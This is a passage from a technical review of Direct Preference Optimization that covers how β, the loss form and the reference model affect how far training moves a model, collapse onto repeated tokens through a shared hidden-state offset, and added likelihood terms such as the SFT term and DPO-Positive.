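Tulu 2 did best at β = 0.02. At β = 0.01 it scored lower than before DPO, and at β = 0.005 its output was degenerate. Yet the degenerate model ranked more pairs correctly than any other Tulu 2 model in the table. Both starting models gave the rejected response the higher probability in more than half of the pairs, and reversing such a ranking takes a large margin. Training with a low β allows margins that large, but it can also ruin the model's output.

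Liu and colleagues compared the Mistral models with their reference model token by token. As β fell, more tokens had probabilities very different from the reference model's. Among frequent tokens, the one that marks the end of a response lost the most probability, and the models wrote longer answers. A penalty on whole responses does little to prevent such concentrated changes. If one token in a 200-token response loses 10 nats of log-probability, it becomes about 22,000 times less likely, but the average change is only 0.05 nats per token.

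The choice of β also affected how DPO compared with other methods. Zephyr, an earlier model trained with DPO from the same Mistral model at β = 0.1, scored 13.4. ORPO, which uses no reference model, scored 14.7 in a comparable setting, so it seemed better than DPO. But DPO scored 16.3 at β = 0.01, higher than ORPO.

Liu and colleagues then removed the reference model from the DPO loss. They prove that the resulting loss corresponds to maximizing reward plus an entropy bonus, with no KL penalty. The best model trained with this loss scored 12.8, at β = 100, and its answers averaged 745 tokens, compared with 359 for the best DPO model. At β = 100, training on a pair stops almost as soon as the model ranks it correctly, because the pair's weight in the gradient falls to 1% of its maximum once the model favors the preferred response by 0.05 nats.

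Using a stronger model as the reference changed the best β by a factor of 50 or more. With a stronger Mistral model as reference, the original Mistral model scored 20.3 at β = 1 and 17.2 at β = 0.01. Tulu 2 did best with Llama 3 70B as reference, scoring 11.2 at β = 1. With the stronger Mistral model as reference, Tulu 2 degenerated at β = 0.1 and below, although β = 0.1 was safe with its other two references. The researchers suggest that the reference has to be similar enough to the model being trained.

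The October 2026 paper *GAW-PO* found a similar optimum in a more recent sweep. It trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for one epoch on 209,000 pairs, with β between 0.2 and 0.002. DPO's average score peaked near β = 0.02. At β = 0.002, the model had lost almost all its ability in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. The benchmarks for these skills mostly have answers that a program can check, so a judge's preferences cannot explain the drop. But every run used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, five times the rate used for DPO in the paper's main comparison. The collapse may not occur at the same β with a lower learning rate.

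The paper's method multiplies each rejected token's contribution to the loss by a weight between 0 and 1. In a control at β = 0.002, the researchers gave all rejected tokens the same weight, 0.489, the average under their method. The model scored 45.7 on average, compared with 39.9 before preference training and 47.8 with individual weights. A constant weight was therefore enough to prevent the general collapse, although the score on one coding test still fell from 68.8 to 62.4.

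This weight makes the loss rise when both responses become less probable by the same factor, a change that leaves the standard loss unaffected. If both responses lose 10 nats, the weighted margin falls by 10 − 4.89 = 5.1 nats, which raises the loss. The experiment did not test whether this prevented the collapse, but it shows that a model can stay useful at a β that ruins it under the standard loss.

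### Why deviation first rises and then falls with β

All these sweeps except the August 2026 experiment by Kruzhilov, mentioned earlier, are compatible with the usual rule that a lower β lets the model move further from its reference. Kruzhilov trained a Qwen3 model on the HelpSteer3 preference data at a fixed learning rate, using plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) without the rescaling that Adam applies. The initial gradient was proportional to β to within about 2% over a twentyfold range, as expected from the loss formula.

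A simple model of stopping explains what follows. Suppose that training on a pair effectively ends when the push on its margin falls below some small value τ, because of noise, a decaying learning rate or a limited number of steps. The stopping margin Δ* then satisfies

β · σ(−βΔ*) = τ.

Since σ(−z) = 1/(1 + e^z), this gives e^(βΔ*) = β/τ − 1, and therefore

Δ* = (1/β) · ln(β/τ − 1).

The formula applies only when β is above 2τ, because below that the initial push of β/2 is too weak to move the model. In Kruzhilov's runs, τ is about 0.0006, so training should produce no movement when β is below 0.0012. The formula gives a stopping margin of about 420 nats at β = 0.002, 275 at β = 0.01 and 51 at β = 0.1.

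The stopping margin has a hump because β appears in two places in the formula. Lowering β raises the factor 1/β, since the push fades more slowly, but it also lowers the logarithm, since the push starts closer to τ. As β falls, the first effect is larger and the margin grows until it peaks at about 460 nats, when β is about 4.6τ, or 0.0028 here. The margin then shrinks if β falls further, because the drop in the logarithm outweighs the rise in 1/β.

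The following table compares these predictions with Kruzhilov's measurements on unseen pairs. Margins are in nats, and the last column is the reverse KL in nats per token.

| β | Predicted stopping margin | Measured average margin | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | no movement | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | no movement | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.005 | 398 | 120 | 0.84 |
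| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.02 | 174 | 45 | 0.29 |
| 0.075 | 64 | 22 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 12 | 0.01 |

The measured margins and the KL both rise and fall where the formula predicts. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Kruzhilov estimated τ from the same sweep, partly from the position of the peak. The measured averages are also well below the predictions, which describe a single pair trained until learning stops.

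At β = 0.001, the model moved 0.35 nats per token from its reference, further than at β = 0.02, so the prediction of no movement is wrong. A weak push still adds up over thousands of steps, and similar pairs can push in the same direction. The sweep therefore shows a slowdown at low β rather than a sharp cutoff.

The peak also depends on the learning rate. In Kruzhilov's analysis, τ is inversely proportional to the learning rate, because with larger steps a weaker gradient can still change the model. Doubling the learning rate should therefore halve the β at which the model moves furthest, from about 0.0028 to 0.0014, and double the largest stopping margin.

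### Equal losses, different models

The DPO loss depends on β and the margin only through their product. A margin of 100 nats at β = 0.01 gives the same loss, 0.313, as a margin of 50 nats at β = 0.02. Two runs can therefore have the same loss even though one has moved much further from its reference.

Kruzhilov produced such a pair by training Qwen3 on UltraFeedback. One run used β = 0.01 with a learning rate of 0.001, and the other used β = 0.02 with half that learning rate. After six epochs, their validation losses were 0.521 and 0.522, but their KLs were 0.81 and 0.28 nats per token. The model with the higher KL also had a lower length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, 49% compared with 62%. In a similar pair on HelpSteer3, the KLs differed by a factor of ten. On a noisier dialogue dataset, the two loss curves did not match as closely, but the KL was still two to three times higher at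 the lower β.

A developer who compares values of β by their validation loss could therefore choose the worse model. Kruzhilov suggests dividing the loss by β and subtracting a constant so that the loss starts at zero. Its slope with respect to the margin Δ becomes −σ(−βΔ), which is −1/2 at the start for every β. The optimum stays the same, but β no longer multiplies the size of each step, and the stopping margin always grows as β falls. With SGD, the change is equivalent to adjusting the learning rate. In eight pairs of runs with matched learning rates, Kruzhilov found no significant difference in quality between the two forms of the loss.

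### Reconciling the sweeps

In Rafailov and colleagues' results, quality rises and then falls as the model moves away from its reference. In Kruzhilov's, the model's distance from its reference rises and then falls as β decreases. A low score at a low β could therefore mean that the model moved too far or that it hardly moved at all.

Comparing a model's score with its starting score helps show whether training changed it a lot or hardly at all, because a model that hardly changes should score about the same as before. Tulu 2 fell below its starting score at β = 0.01, and the Olmo 3 model lost almost all its abilities at β = 0.002. Both models must have changed a great deal, which is consistent with the usual rule that lowering β risks letting a model move too far from its starting point.

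The choice of optimizer explains much of the apparent conflict. The *GAW-PO* sweep used AdamW, a variant of Adam, which largely cancels the effect of β on step size unless the gradients are tiny. Kruzhilov estimates from the gradients in two runs that, at the start of training, steps shrink to half their normal size when β is about 10⁻⁵ in one run and 7 × 10⁻⁷ in the other. These thresholds are much lower later in training. In his own AdamW runs, the model hardly changed at β = 10⁻⁶ but clearly learned at β = 0.001.

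Rafailov and colleagues used RMSProp, another adaptive optimizer, so the same should apply to their sweep. With either optimizer, β = 0.002 should still be far above the range where steps become too small, but with SGD at Kruzhilov's learning rate, it is just below the peak. So the same β can produce aggressive training in one experiment and slower training in another.

Even with SGD, a higher β still means a lower KL over the values that most developers use. In Kruzhilov's sweep, KL fell from 1.00 to 0.01 nats per token as β rose from 0.0025 to 0.3. The exception at lower values matters mainly to developers who keep lowering β, hoping for a stronger effect, without adjusting the learning rate.

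### What a sweep cannot separate

Changing β alters the optimum, the relative weights of the pairs, the margin at which training on a pair effectively stops and, with SGD, the size of each step. A sweep over β with a fixed learning rate and number of epochs measures the combined effect of all four. Dividing the loss by β removes the effect on initial step size, but the other three effects remain linked because they all come from the same function σ(−βΔ), where Δ is the margin.

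Comparing runs at equal KL is somewhat more informative. If quality at a given KL is the same for every β, then β matters mainly because it changes how far training moves the model from the reference, as Gao and colleagues found for the KL penalty in RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues fitted a single curve for each loss and model size, across values of β and checkpoints, which suggests the same is true of DPO. But an average KL can hide extreme changes in a few tokens, like those Liu and colleagues found, and two models with the same KL can differ from the reference in different ways.

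A sweep over β also cannot separate the strength of the KL penalty from the noise in people's choices. In the RLHF objective, the penalty has a coefficient λ. If people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/s), where a larger s means noisier choices, DPO's derivation gives a preference probability of σ((λ/s) · Δ), so the β in the loss is λ/s. Halving λ and doubling s both halve β. If a low β works best, the reason may therefore be that the labels are noisy rather than that the model should move far from its reference.

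### Changing β or the reference during training

If the best β depends on the data and the reference, a single fixed value may suit few of the pairs. *β-DPO* (2024) therefore adapts β during training to the quality of the data and the difficulty of the examples. Giving pairs different values of β also changes their weights in the gradient. A pair with β = 0.2 starts with four times the weight of a pair with β = 0.05, but its weight falls to 1% of its initial value at a margin of 26 nats instead of 106. Adam does not cancel this difference. Adapting β therefore partly determines which pairs the model trains on and for how long.

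*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces ε-DPO, which adjusts β separately for each pair. It estimates how the model would behave if β were slightly higher or lower, and checks whether the log-probability gap between the two responses changes steadily in one direction. The estimate reuses outputs that the current and reference models have already computed, so it adds little computation. Models trained with ε-DPO did better on general chatbot benchmarks than those trained with existing methods. They also performed better at a given KL than models trained with a penalty that was loosened for all pairs.

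The second comparison is more informative. A method that beats DPO only at β = 0.1 may do so because its average β is lower, since Liu and colleagues improved both of their models just by lowering β. Beating DPO with a uniformly lower β is evidence that pairs differ in how much regularization they need. Chatbot scores do not directly measure displacement or collapse, so this result is not evidence about either.

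A third approach, TR-DPO, keeps β fixed and updates the reference model. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) describes two versions. The soft update moves the reference's parameters slightly toward the trained model's at every step. The hard update replaces the reference with the trained model after a set number of steps. DPO training slows because the push on each pair fades, and a hard update restores the push to β/2 by resetting every margin to zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead justifies the method by saying that a KL penalty grows during training until it dominates the loss, but the DPO loss contains no such penalty.

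Moving the reference also weakens the regularization toward the original model. Suppose each round of training reaches the exact optimum for the same reward before the reference is replaced. After one round, the model's distribution is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). After k rounds, it is proportional to π_ref · exp(k · r/β), which is the optimum for a coefficient of β/k. In the three-response example, ten rounds at β = 1 give the same probabilities, (0.983, 0.017, 0.0001), as one round at β = 0.1.

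Real training runs do not reach the optimum in each round, so the path training takes can still affect the result. In one of the TR-DPO paper's experiments, DPO and IPO raised the probability of responses outside the data. With a moving reference, both methods lowered the probability of those responses and raised that of the preferred ones. If β worked only through the optimum, a weaker constraint toward the original model should not have helped. Showing that the moving reference caused the improvement would also require running ordinary DPO at lower values of β and comparing all the models at the same KL divergence from the original reference.

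## Measurements inside the model: how training ends in collapse

A β sweep measures what models write and how far their probabilities move, but not what changes inside the network. In October 2026, Li and colleagues compared models' final hidden states, the vectors from which a language model computes its next-token logits, before and after preference training. Training had moved these vectors in nearly the same direction at every position of every response. When this shared shift raises one token's logit far enough above the others, the model repeats that token over and over.

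### Seventeen models trained to rank

Most of the runs use a loss that ranks four responses at once. For two responses, it becomes

L = −log σ(β · [s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)]),

where s is a response's average log-probability per token. There is no reference model. The main dataset consists of 5,383 lists of driving responses, ordered by the severity of their physical consequences. Li and colleagues also trained on pairs from UltraFeedback. In most runs they trained only a small set of added weights, known as a LoRA adapter. The base budget was three passes over the data, or 504 steps on the driving lists.

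Of 17 base-model lineages with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 14 collapsed within six times the base budget. In 12 of them, most of the probability withdrawn from the model's former choices went to a single token. The other two cycled through forms of "collision" or "crash". A run counts as collapsed once one token takes most of the withdrawn probability, even if the sampled text still looks normal. In three of the 14, fewer than a quarter of the samples were degenerate. Two of the three models that did not collapse, Phi-3-mini and Gemma-2-2B, received at most three times the base budget, so only Llama-3.2-3B completed the full six without collapsing.

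Adapters are not the cause of the collapse, since Llama-2-7B also collapsed at step 250 when the researchers trained all its parameters. They had predicted a collapse between steps 200 and 300, based on the summed learning rate at which two earlier runs failed.

### A shift that cancels in the comparison

To measure the shift, the researchers run the trained and original models over the same rejected responses and take the difference between their hidden states at each position. The average difference is the common-mode offset, and the residual is what remains at each position after subtracting it. In six runs, offsets computed from single responses had a median cosine similarity above 0.97 with their overall mean, where 1 means the same direction. The cosine similarity between the offsets for preferred and rejected responses ranged from 0.83 to 0.996.

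An example shows why the loss barely changes under such a shift. Suppose a token has a probability of e⁻²⁰, about two in a billion, at every position, and the offset raises its logit by 25 nats relative to the others. The odds that the model writes it become e⁵, or 148 to 1, and every other token loses 5.0 nats of log-probability. If neither response contains the raised token, the average log-probability of each response falls by 5.0 nats and the difference between them stays the same.

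Real offsets come close to this. When Li and colleagues added the offset from the main driving run to the original model, scores fell by 65.1 nats per token for preferred responses and 65.2 for rejected ones. In the four collapsing runs they tested, the offset lowered both scores by 15 to 65 nats but changed the margin in an average list by less than 3.

Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred driving responses also produced a shared offset, but it raised no token's logit by more than 3.4 nats. The ranking loss made the offset larger and turned it toward particular tokens. These were often rare tokens with unusually large unembeddings, although on UltraFeedback Llama-2 collapsed onto the ordinary fragment "Conf". In the original models, the token that later took over was typically 17 to 39 nats below the most likely token, whereas the squeezing effect favors tokens that are already likely.

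### Keeping, hiding, injecting and removing the offset

Four interventions test whether the offset causes the collapse or merely accompanies it.

The researchers first added either the offset or the residual to the original model's hidden states. With the offset alone, the repeated token ranked first at nearly every position. This was more often than in the fully trained model, so the residual partly counteracts the offset. The residual alone rarely made the token rank first.

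They then subtracted the offset from the hidden states of rejected responses during training, so that the loss was computed without it. In the main Llama-2 run, most of the offset's length remained, but it no longer pointed toward any token and no collapse followed. The change did not guarantee good text. In an UltraFeedback run that also used it, a reward model scored the trained model's samples above the original model's on only 20% of prompts.

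Adding a trained offset to an untrained copy of the model made the repeated token dominate on every unseen prompt, while random directions of the same length did not. Removing the offset's component along that token's unembedding made the model collapse onto a different token instead.

Finally, they subtracted half of the offset's effect on the logits while a collapsed model was generating text. Degenerate samples fell from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts, and the log-probability of preferred responses recovered by 8.7 nats per token. Lowering only the repeated token's logit left 22% of samples degenerate, because the model repeated another rare token instead. The repaired model wrote normal text but not in the training data's answer format, which it had never learned.

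The half-strength offset also collapses a healthy model, but a quarter-strength one does not. Li and colleagues explain this with a ratio they call the dose, which is the logit advantage that the offset gives a token divided by the original model's preference for its own top token. When only the offset is added, a dose above 1 arithmetically puts the token on top. Less obviously, across 510 snapshots of actual training, no token with a median dose below 1 led at a majority of positions. A dose above 1 was not always enough for a token to lead at most positions, since in Llama-3.2-3B the token "e" reached a dose of 2.75 but led at only 29% of them.

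### The per-token stopping margin

The size the offset reaches depends on how long the loss keeps pushing the two responses apart. Li and colleagues measure this with a per-token stopping margin, the margin at which the number inside σ reaches 5. At that point, the push is about 1% as strong as when the number is 0. This measure is simpler than Kruzhilov's stopping margin, which also depends on the learning rate.

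Write m for the difference between the two responses in average log-probability per token, measured relative to the reference model if there is one. For the per-token ranking loss, βm = 5 gives

m = 5/β = 5/0.12 ≈ 42 nats.

SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, introduced as a simpler alternative to DPO, also averages over tokens and has no reference model. It subtracts a target γ inside the loss, so βm − γ = 5 and

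m = 5/β + γ/β = 5/2.5 + 1/2.5 = 2.4 nats.

Standard DPO adds up log-probabilities over the whole response. If both responses have n tokens, the total margin is nm, so βnm = 5. With the average of 182 tokens in the UltraFeedback pairs,

m = 5/(βn) = 5/(0.1 × 182) ≈ 0.3 nats.

The same step converts β between the two kinds of loss. Since β_sum · nm = β_avg · m, it follows that

β_avg = n · β_sum.

A β of 0.1 in standard DPO corresponds to about 18 in a length-averaged loss. The conversion is exact only when both responses have the same length, because averaging gives each token in the longer response less weight.

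Published values of β are easy to misread without this conversion. *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open chat models, uses length-normalized DPO with β = 5, which is several times looser than the usual 0.1 even though the number is 50 times as large. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) uses the same setting for seven of its eight models. It uses β = 0.5 for the eighth, and this lower value raises the per-token stopping margin from 1 nat to 10. The conversions in the table assume 182-token responses and omit γ.

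| Loss | β as written | Equivalent β in standard DPO | Stopping margin per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 nats |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 0.027 | 1 nat |
| SimPO, γ = 1 | 2.5 | 0.014 | 2.4 nats |
| Per-token ranking | 0.12 | 0.0007 | 42 nats |

The β that ruined the ranking models is thus equivalent to a DPO β lower than the values that damaged Tulu 2 (0.005) and Olmo 3 (0.002) in the earlier sweeps. SimPO's usual setting falls near the best values for DPO.

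Comparisons between methods can also be uneven. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* tuned β from 0.01 to 0.3 for standard DPO, but from 0.3 to 3 for SimPO and the paper's length-averaged version of DPO. For 182-token responses, standard DPO's range is equivalent to about 1.8 to 55 in a length-averaged loss, so the averaged losses mostly had much larger stopping margins.

### What each loss did

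Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on the same UltraFeedback pairs with each loss, and repeated most runs with three times the training budget, or nine passes over the data. They also ran SimPO on other models. Each table cell gives the result at the original budget, then at three times that budget. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 scored the trained model's sample higher than the starting model's.

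| Loss and starting model | Dose | Degenerate samples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 1.92 / not run | 99% / not run | 25% / not run |
| Per-token ranking with a reference | 1.91 / 4.53 | 99% / 99% | 26% / 17% |
| SimPO, adapter | 0.29 / 0.53 | 0.7% / 28% | 7% / 6% |
| SimPO, all parameters | 0.33 / 1.29 | 0.7% / 80% | 10% / 7% |
| SimPO, all parameters, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.52 / 1.30 | 30% / 86% | 13% / 3% |
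| SimPO, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 0.15 / 0.19 | 1.3% / 0% | 63% / 34% |
| Standard DPO | 0.08 / 0.12 | 3% / 1% | 68% / 66% |

SimPO performed badly when training started from base models, even before any single token dominated its output. Its samples turned into strings of unrelated words, which repetition counts do not detect. Adding SimPO's offset to the original model did not produce such strings, so the offset explains the repetition but not the incoherence.

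Starting from a fine-tuned model made a large difference. With the SimPO checkpoint and settings from Meng and colleagues, the shorter run improved the model. This fits earlier results. Meng and colleagues found that a fine-tuned Mistral model scored 21.5% on AlpacaEval 2 with SimPO and 15.1% with DPO, and *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports an average gain of 5.2 points from SimPO on a fine-tuned Llama model. Meng and colleagues credited a small learning rate, varied data and the robustness of language models for keeping KL low without a penalty. In Li and colleagues' longer run, these conditions were no longer enough to preserve quality, although no token took over. Li and colleagues also transplanted an offset from a collapsed SimPO model into the fine-tuned checkpoint. The dose was 1.12, compared with 1.27 in the corresponding base model, which suggests that fine-tuning delays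 this collapse but does not rule it out.

*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) reports an earlier result consistent with the role of the stopping margin. SimPO collapsed when trained for three epochs with β = 0.1, which corresponds to a per-token stopping margin of at least 50 nats. The researchers went back to β = 2.5 and one epoch, so the result does not separate the effect of β from that of longer training. They also wrote that a larger β lets the model explore more, which is the opposite of what the formula implies.

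### What "regularization strength" means

Adding a reference model to the per-token loss barely changed the outcome. The offset was about as long, the dose was the same, and 99% of samples were still degenerate. As in DPO, the reference only adds a fixed number to each pair's margin, so it does not correct a model that moves both responses in the same direction.

The strength of regularization in these losses therefore depends on the stopping margin, which is the separation per token at which the loss's gradient fades. This margin depends on β, whether the loss sums or averages over tokens, response length and any target margin, so neither β alone nor the presence of a reference determines the strength. Standard DPO at β = 0.1 has a stopping margin of 0.3 nats per token for 182-token responses, 5 nats for ten-token responses and 50 for a single token. Moving the same β from long chat answers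 to short labels makes the regularization much weaker per token.

A low stopping margin does not fully explain DPO's safety. Li and colleagues trained with standard DPO at values of β down to 0.0003, where the per-token stopping margin is about 92 nats, yet the dose never passed 1. One possible reason is that a margin summed over tokens changes under a shared shift when the responses differ in length. If every token loses 5 nats, a 150-token preferred response loses 750 nats and a 200-token rejected one loses 1,000, so the margin rises by 250 nats. Another possible reason is that training ended long before the margins grew that large. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

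A low stopping margin doesn't ensure good text either. With β = 10, the per-token loss stopped at a margin of 0.5 nats, close to standard DPO's, but its samples degraded into the same unrelated words as SimPO's. The researchers tested the added reference only at low values of β (0.12 on UltraFeedback and 0.12 to 0.40 on the driving lists), where the loss pushes very hard. They showed that a reference cannot prevent collapse at those values, but it might still help when the loss pushes less hard.

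The comparison of losses also mainly uses base models and one preference dataset, and most settings were run only once. The main settings on both datasets were run three times each, and the repeat runs collapsed onto the same token as the first.

### Better ranking, worse text

Across 17 Llama-2 runs on UltraFeedback, models that ranked unseen pairs more accurately tended to write worse text. The rank correlation between accuracy and win rate was −0.78 when the Skywork reward model judged the text and −0.79 when ArmoRM did, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. SimPO, with all parameters trained and three times the budget, ranked 76% of pairs correctly and won on 7% of prompts, while standard DPO ranked 63% correctly and won on 68%.

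Much of this correlation reflects differences between losses, so it does not mean that improving the ranking always harms the text. But the same pattern appeared within SimPO training from the fine-tuned model. As the budget tripled, accuracy rose from 67% to 75% and the win rate fell from 63% to 34%. Both judges are reward models rather than people, and they disagreed on some runs. For example, one run trained with the per-token loss won 24% of prompts under Skywork and 45% under ArmoRM.

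The offset may give an earlier warning than ranking accuracy. In seven of nine collapsing lineages, the token that took over had already been among the eight that the offset raised most, in one case 1,200 steps earlier. The researchers found this by looking back at finished runs and have not used it to stop a run.

### Other measurements of hidden states

Independent evidence supports a shared shift but conflicts on its direction. *D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO at β = 1. On unseen prompts, most changes in the final hidden state had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with the average change. Adding a steering vector made the original model behave more like the trained one, and subtracting the average shift from the trained model nearly restored the original behavior.

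Raina and colleagues equate this vector with the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. Li and colleagues' measurements do not fit that reading. In their collapsing runs, the offset had a cosine of at most 0.16 with the average direction that separates preferred from rejected responses, and in a standard DPO run the cosine was 0.07. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) point out in *MetaSteer* that the derivation gives an exact identity only where two responses first diverge, and that the direction changes with the pair of tokens. The identity therefore does not explain a common shift across prompts, and the supervised control suggests that fine-tuning itself causes part of that shift.

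*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found a related effect in the middle layers of 33 models fine-tuned on narrow topics. The average shift in activations on unrelated text revealed the topic, and adding that shift to a model's activations made it write text resembling its fine-tuning data. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the shift. Li and colleagues' driving lists are similarly narrow, but UltraFeedback covers many topics and still produced collapse, so narrow data cannot be the whole cause.

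At the level of single neurons, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) describes the changes in activation as largely random, with no correlation between a neuron's change and its association with toxic text. Many small changes can still add up to a consistent direction, so a shared final shift remains possible. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) found that DPO bypassed GPT-2 medium's toxic abilities rather than removing them, and that a simple change brought them back. Similarly, Li and colleagues' repaired model had kept its ability to write normal text through the collapse.

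Repetition can also begin when a model fails to stop. *TD-DPO* (2026), a study of dialogue for autism therapy, found that DPO models looped more often and gave the end-of-text token a much lower probability where the reference answer ended. Liu, Liu and Cohan had found that the same token lost the most probability at low β. This can happen without any single word dominating the vocabulary, so a monitor that checks only for a token whose probability is rising could miss it.

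## Added likelihood terms, in experiments and in released models

The DPO loss falls as the margin between the preferred and rejected responses grows, even if both become less likely. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Minor DPO reject penalty to increase training robustness*, trained models at β = 0.02, 0.04, 0.1 and 0.2. In all four runs, the margin grew while both responses became less likely than under the reference model, though a higher β made both declines smaller. Researchers have therefore added terms that depend on the probability of an individual response, or changed how strongly the loss penalizes the rejected one.

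The table below lists four such changes to the loss. Here a⁺ and a⁻ are log(π/π_ref) for the preferred and rejected responses, so Δ = a⁺ − a⁻.

| Method | What it controls | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT term | Log-probability per token of the preferred response | Always |
| DPO-Positive | Fall of the preferred response below its reference probability | After such a fall |
| Gate-DPO | Strength of the push against the rejected response | When that response is already improbable |
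| N-DPO | Sum of the two responses' average token probabilities | When the sum differs from its reference value |

### The SFT term

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, add the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred response:

L = −log σ(βΔ) − α · log π(y⁺)/n,

where n is the number of tokens in the preferred response and α is the weight of the new term. This is a close relative of the term for which theorists proved guarantees under a convexity assumption. Its push on log π(y⁺) is always α/n, while the push from the preference loss, βσ(−βΔ), fades as the margin grows. At β = 0.1, α = 1 and n = 200, the two pushes start at 0.005 and 0.05, so the SFT term is a small addition at first. It becomes the stronger of the two at a margin of 29 nats.

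In the earlier example of entangled gradients, with ‖g⁺‖² = 1 and g⁺·g⁻ = 1.5, adding the SFT term makes the preferred response gain probability whenever the preference push is below 2α/n, which is 0.01 here. At β = 0.1, the preferred response loses probability until the margin reaches 22 nats and then recovers, if the gradients keep these proportions. At β = 0.01, the preference push never exceeds 0.005, so the preferred response gains probability from the start. Lowering β increases the relative weight of the SFT term, so a β that would prolong the decline in plain DPO can prevent it when the SFT term is added.

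Pang and colleagues tested the term on problems with checkable answers. For GSM8K (grade-school math problems), they used Llama-2-70B-Chat to generate 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 problems. They paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, producing 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. They chose β = 0.1 and α = 1 after trying four values of each. They ran similar experiments on MATH (competition problems) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly after one round of training.

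| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| SFT on preferred solutions | 65.2 | 16.8 | 79.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 12.4 | 82.8 |
| SFT on preferred solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 10.5 | 83.5 |
| DPO with the SFT term | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |

On GSM8K, DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred solutions, especially when the model had first been fine-tuned on them. When the SFT term was added to the loss, their log-probability rose. Fine-tuning beforehand could not replace the term, because DPO then reversed the gain in likelihood. The margin between preferred and rejected solutions grew in every case, so it did not distinguish the better runs from the worse ones.

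On MATH, the combination improved on DPO's starting model by 5.2 points and SFT alone improved on it by 4.3, so imitation explains most of the benefit. On GSM8K, the combination beat SFT by 8 points. SFT alone raised the probability of incorrect solutions almost as much as that of correct ones, so training on the contrast between them still helped. Three more rounds, each with new pairs and the previous model as the reference, raised the GSM8K score to 81.6%, while doubling the data in a single round raised it only to 74.8%.

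In these experiments the model itself had written nearly all the solutions, so both responses in a pair started out fairly likely. Pang and colleagues caution that the term may not be necessary for text from other sources, or helpful for open-ended requests without a best answer. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* reports a test closer to those conditions, in which three models were trained for one epoch on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from various other models. The scores are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

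| Model | Before | DPO | DPO with SFT term | DPO-Positive | N-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.2 | 23.7 | 20.1 | 18.2 | 25.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.8 | 21.7 | 4.1 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 4.5 | 9.0 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 9.9 |

With the SFT term, every model scored lower than with DPO alone, and two scored lower than before training. One likely reason is that the term makes a model imitate the preferred responses even where its own would have been better. The Llama result is doubtful, however, because the paper lists no tuning ranges for the SFT term and reports two scores for Llama with that term on the older AlpacaEval 1, 76% in one table and 94% in another. The Mistral result is less extreme, and the model's average on seven reasoning and knowledge benchmarks rose by 3.9 points with the SFT term but fell by 2.8 with DPO alone.

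### A floor under the preferred response

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, penalizes the preferred response only when it falls below its reference probability. In the notation used here, its loss is

L = −log σ(β · [Δ − λ · max(0, −a⁺)]).

The added term is zero as long as the preferred response is at least as likely as under the reference. Xie and colleagues used λ = 50, the value from the original proposal. At that setting, if the log-likelihood of the preferred response falls 1 nat below its reference value, that of the rejected response has to fall 51 nats to bring the loss back to its starting value. The gradient of the preferred response then gets 51 times the weight of the rejected one's. Entangled gradients can lower the preferred response further only if g⁺·g⁻ exceeds 51 · ‖g⁺‖², instead of ‖g⁺‖² in plain DPO.

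This floor is soft because the penalty sits inside σ, so its gradient shrinks with the rest of the loss's gradient. If the preferred response has lost 1 nat and the rejected one 151, the expression in brackets is 100 nats. At β = 0.1, the push that should restore the preferred response is then 0.0002, about 0.5% of DPO's initial push. A large enough fall in the rejected response can therefore offset a fall in the preferred one.

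In the UltraFeedback comparison, DPO-Positive left two models' chat scores almost unchanged from before training and lowered the third's. Average benchmark scores rose slightly for all three, by 0.8 to 1.4 points. The added term seems to have preserved the models' abilities but removed most of the improvement that DPO brought.

### Weakening the push against rejected responses

Xie and colleagues attribute displacement to excessive pressure on rejected responses. They saw DPO models begin to repeat tokens or insert stray symbols at learning rates between 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. Their method, MinorDPO, replaces a⁻ in the loss with max(0, a⁻), so the loss stops pushing down a rejected response's probability once it falls below its probability under the reference model. With MinorDPO, preferred responses gained probability at all four values of β, and training stayed stable at higher learning rates.

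Gate-DPO, the method that Mouiche and Bahi introduced in May 2026, replaces this switch with a gradual one. Its loss is

L = −log σ(β · [a⁺ − w · a⁻]), with w = σ(50 · (s − τ)).

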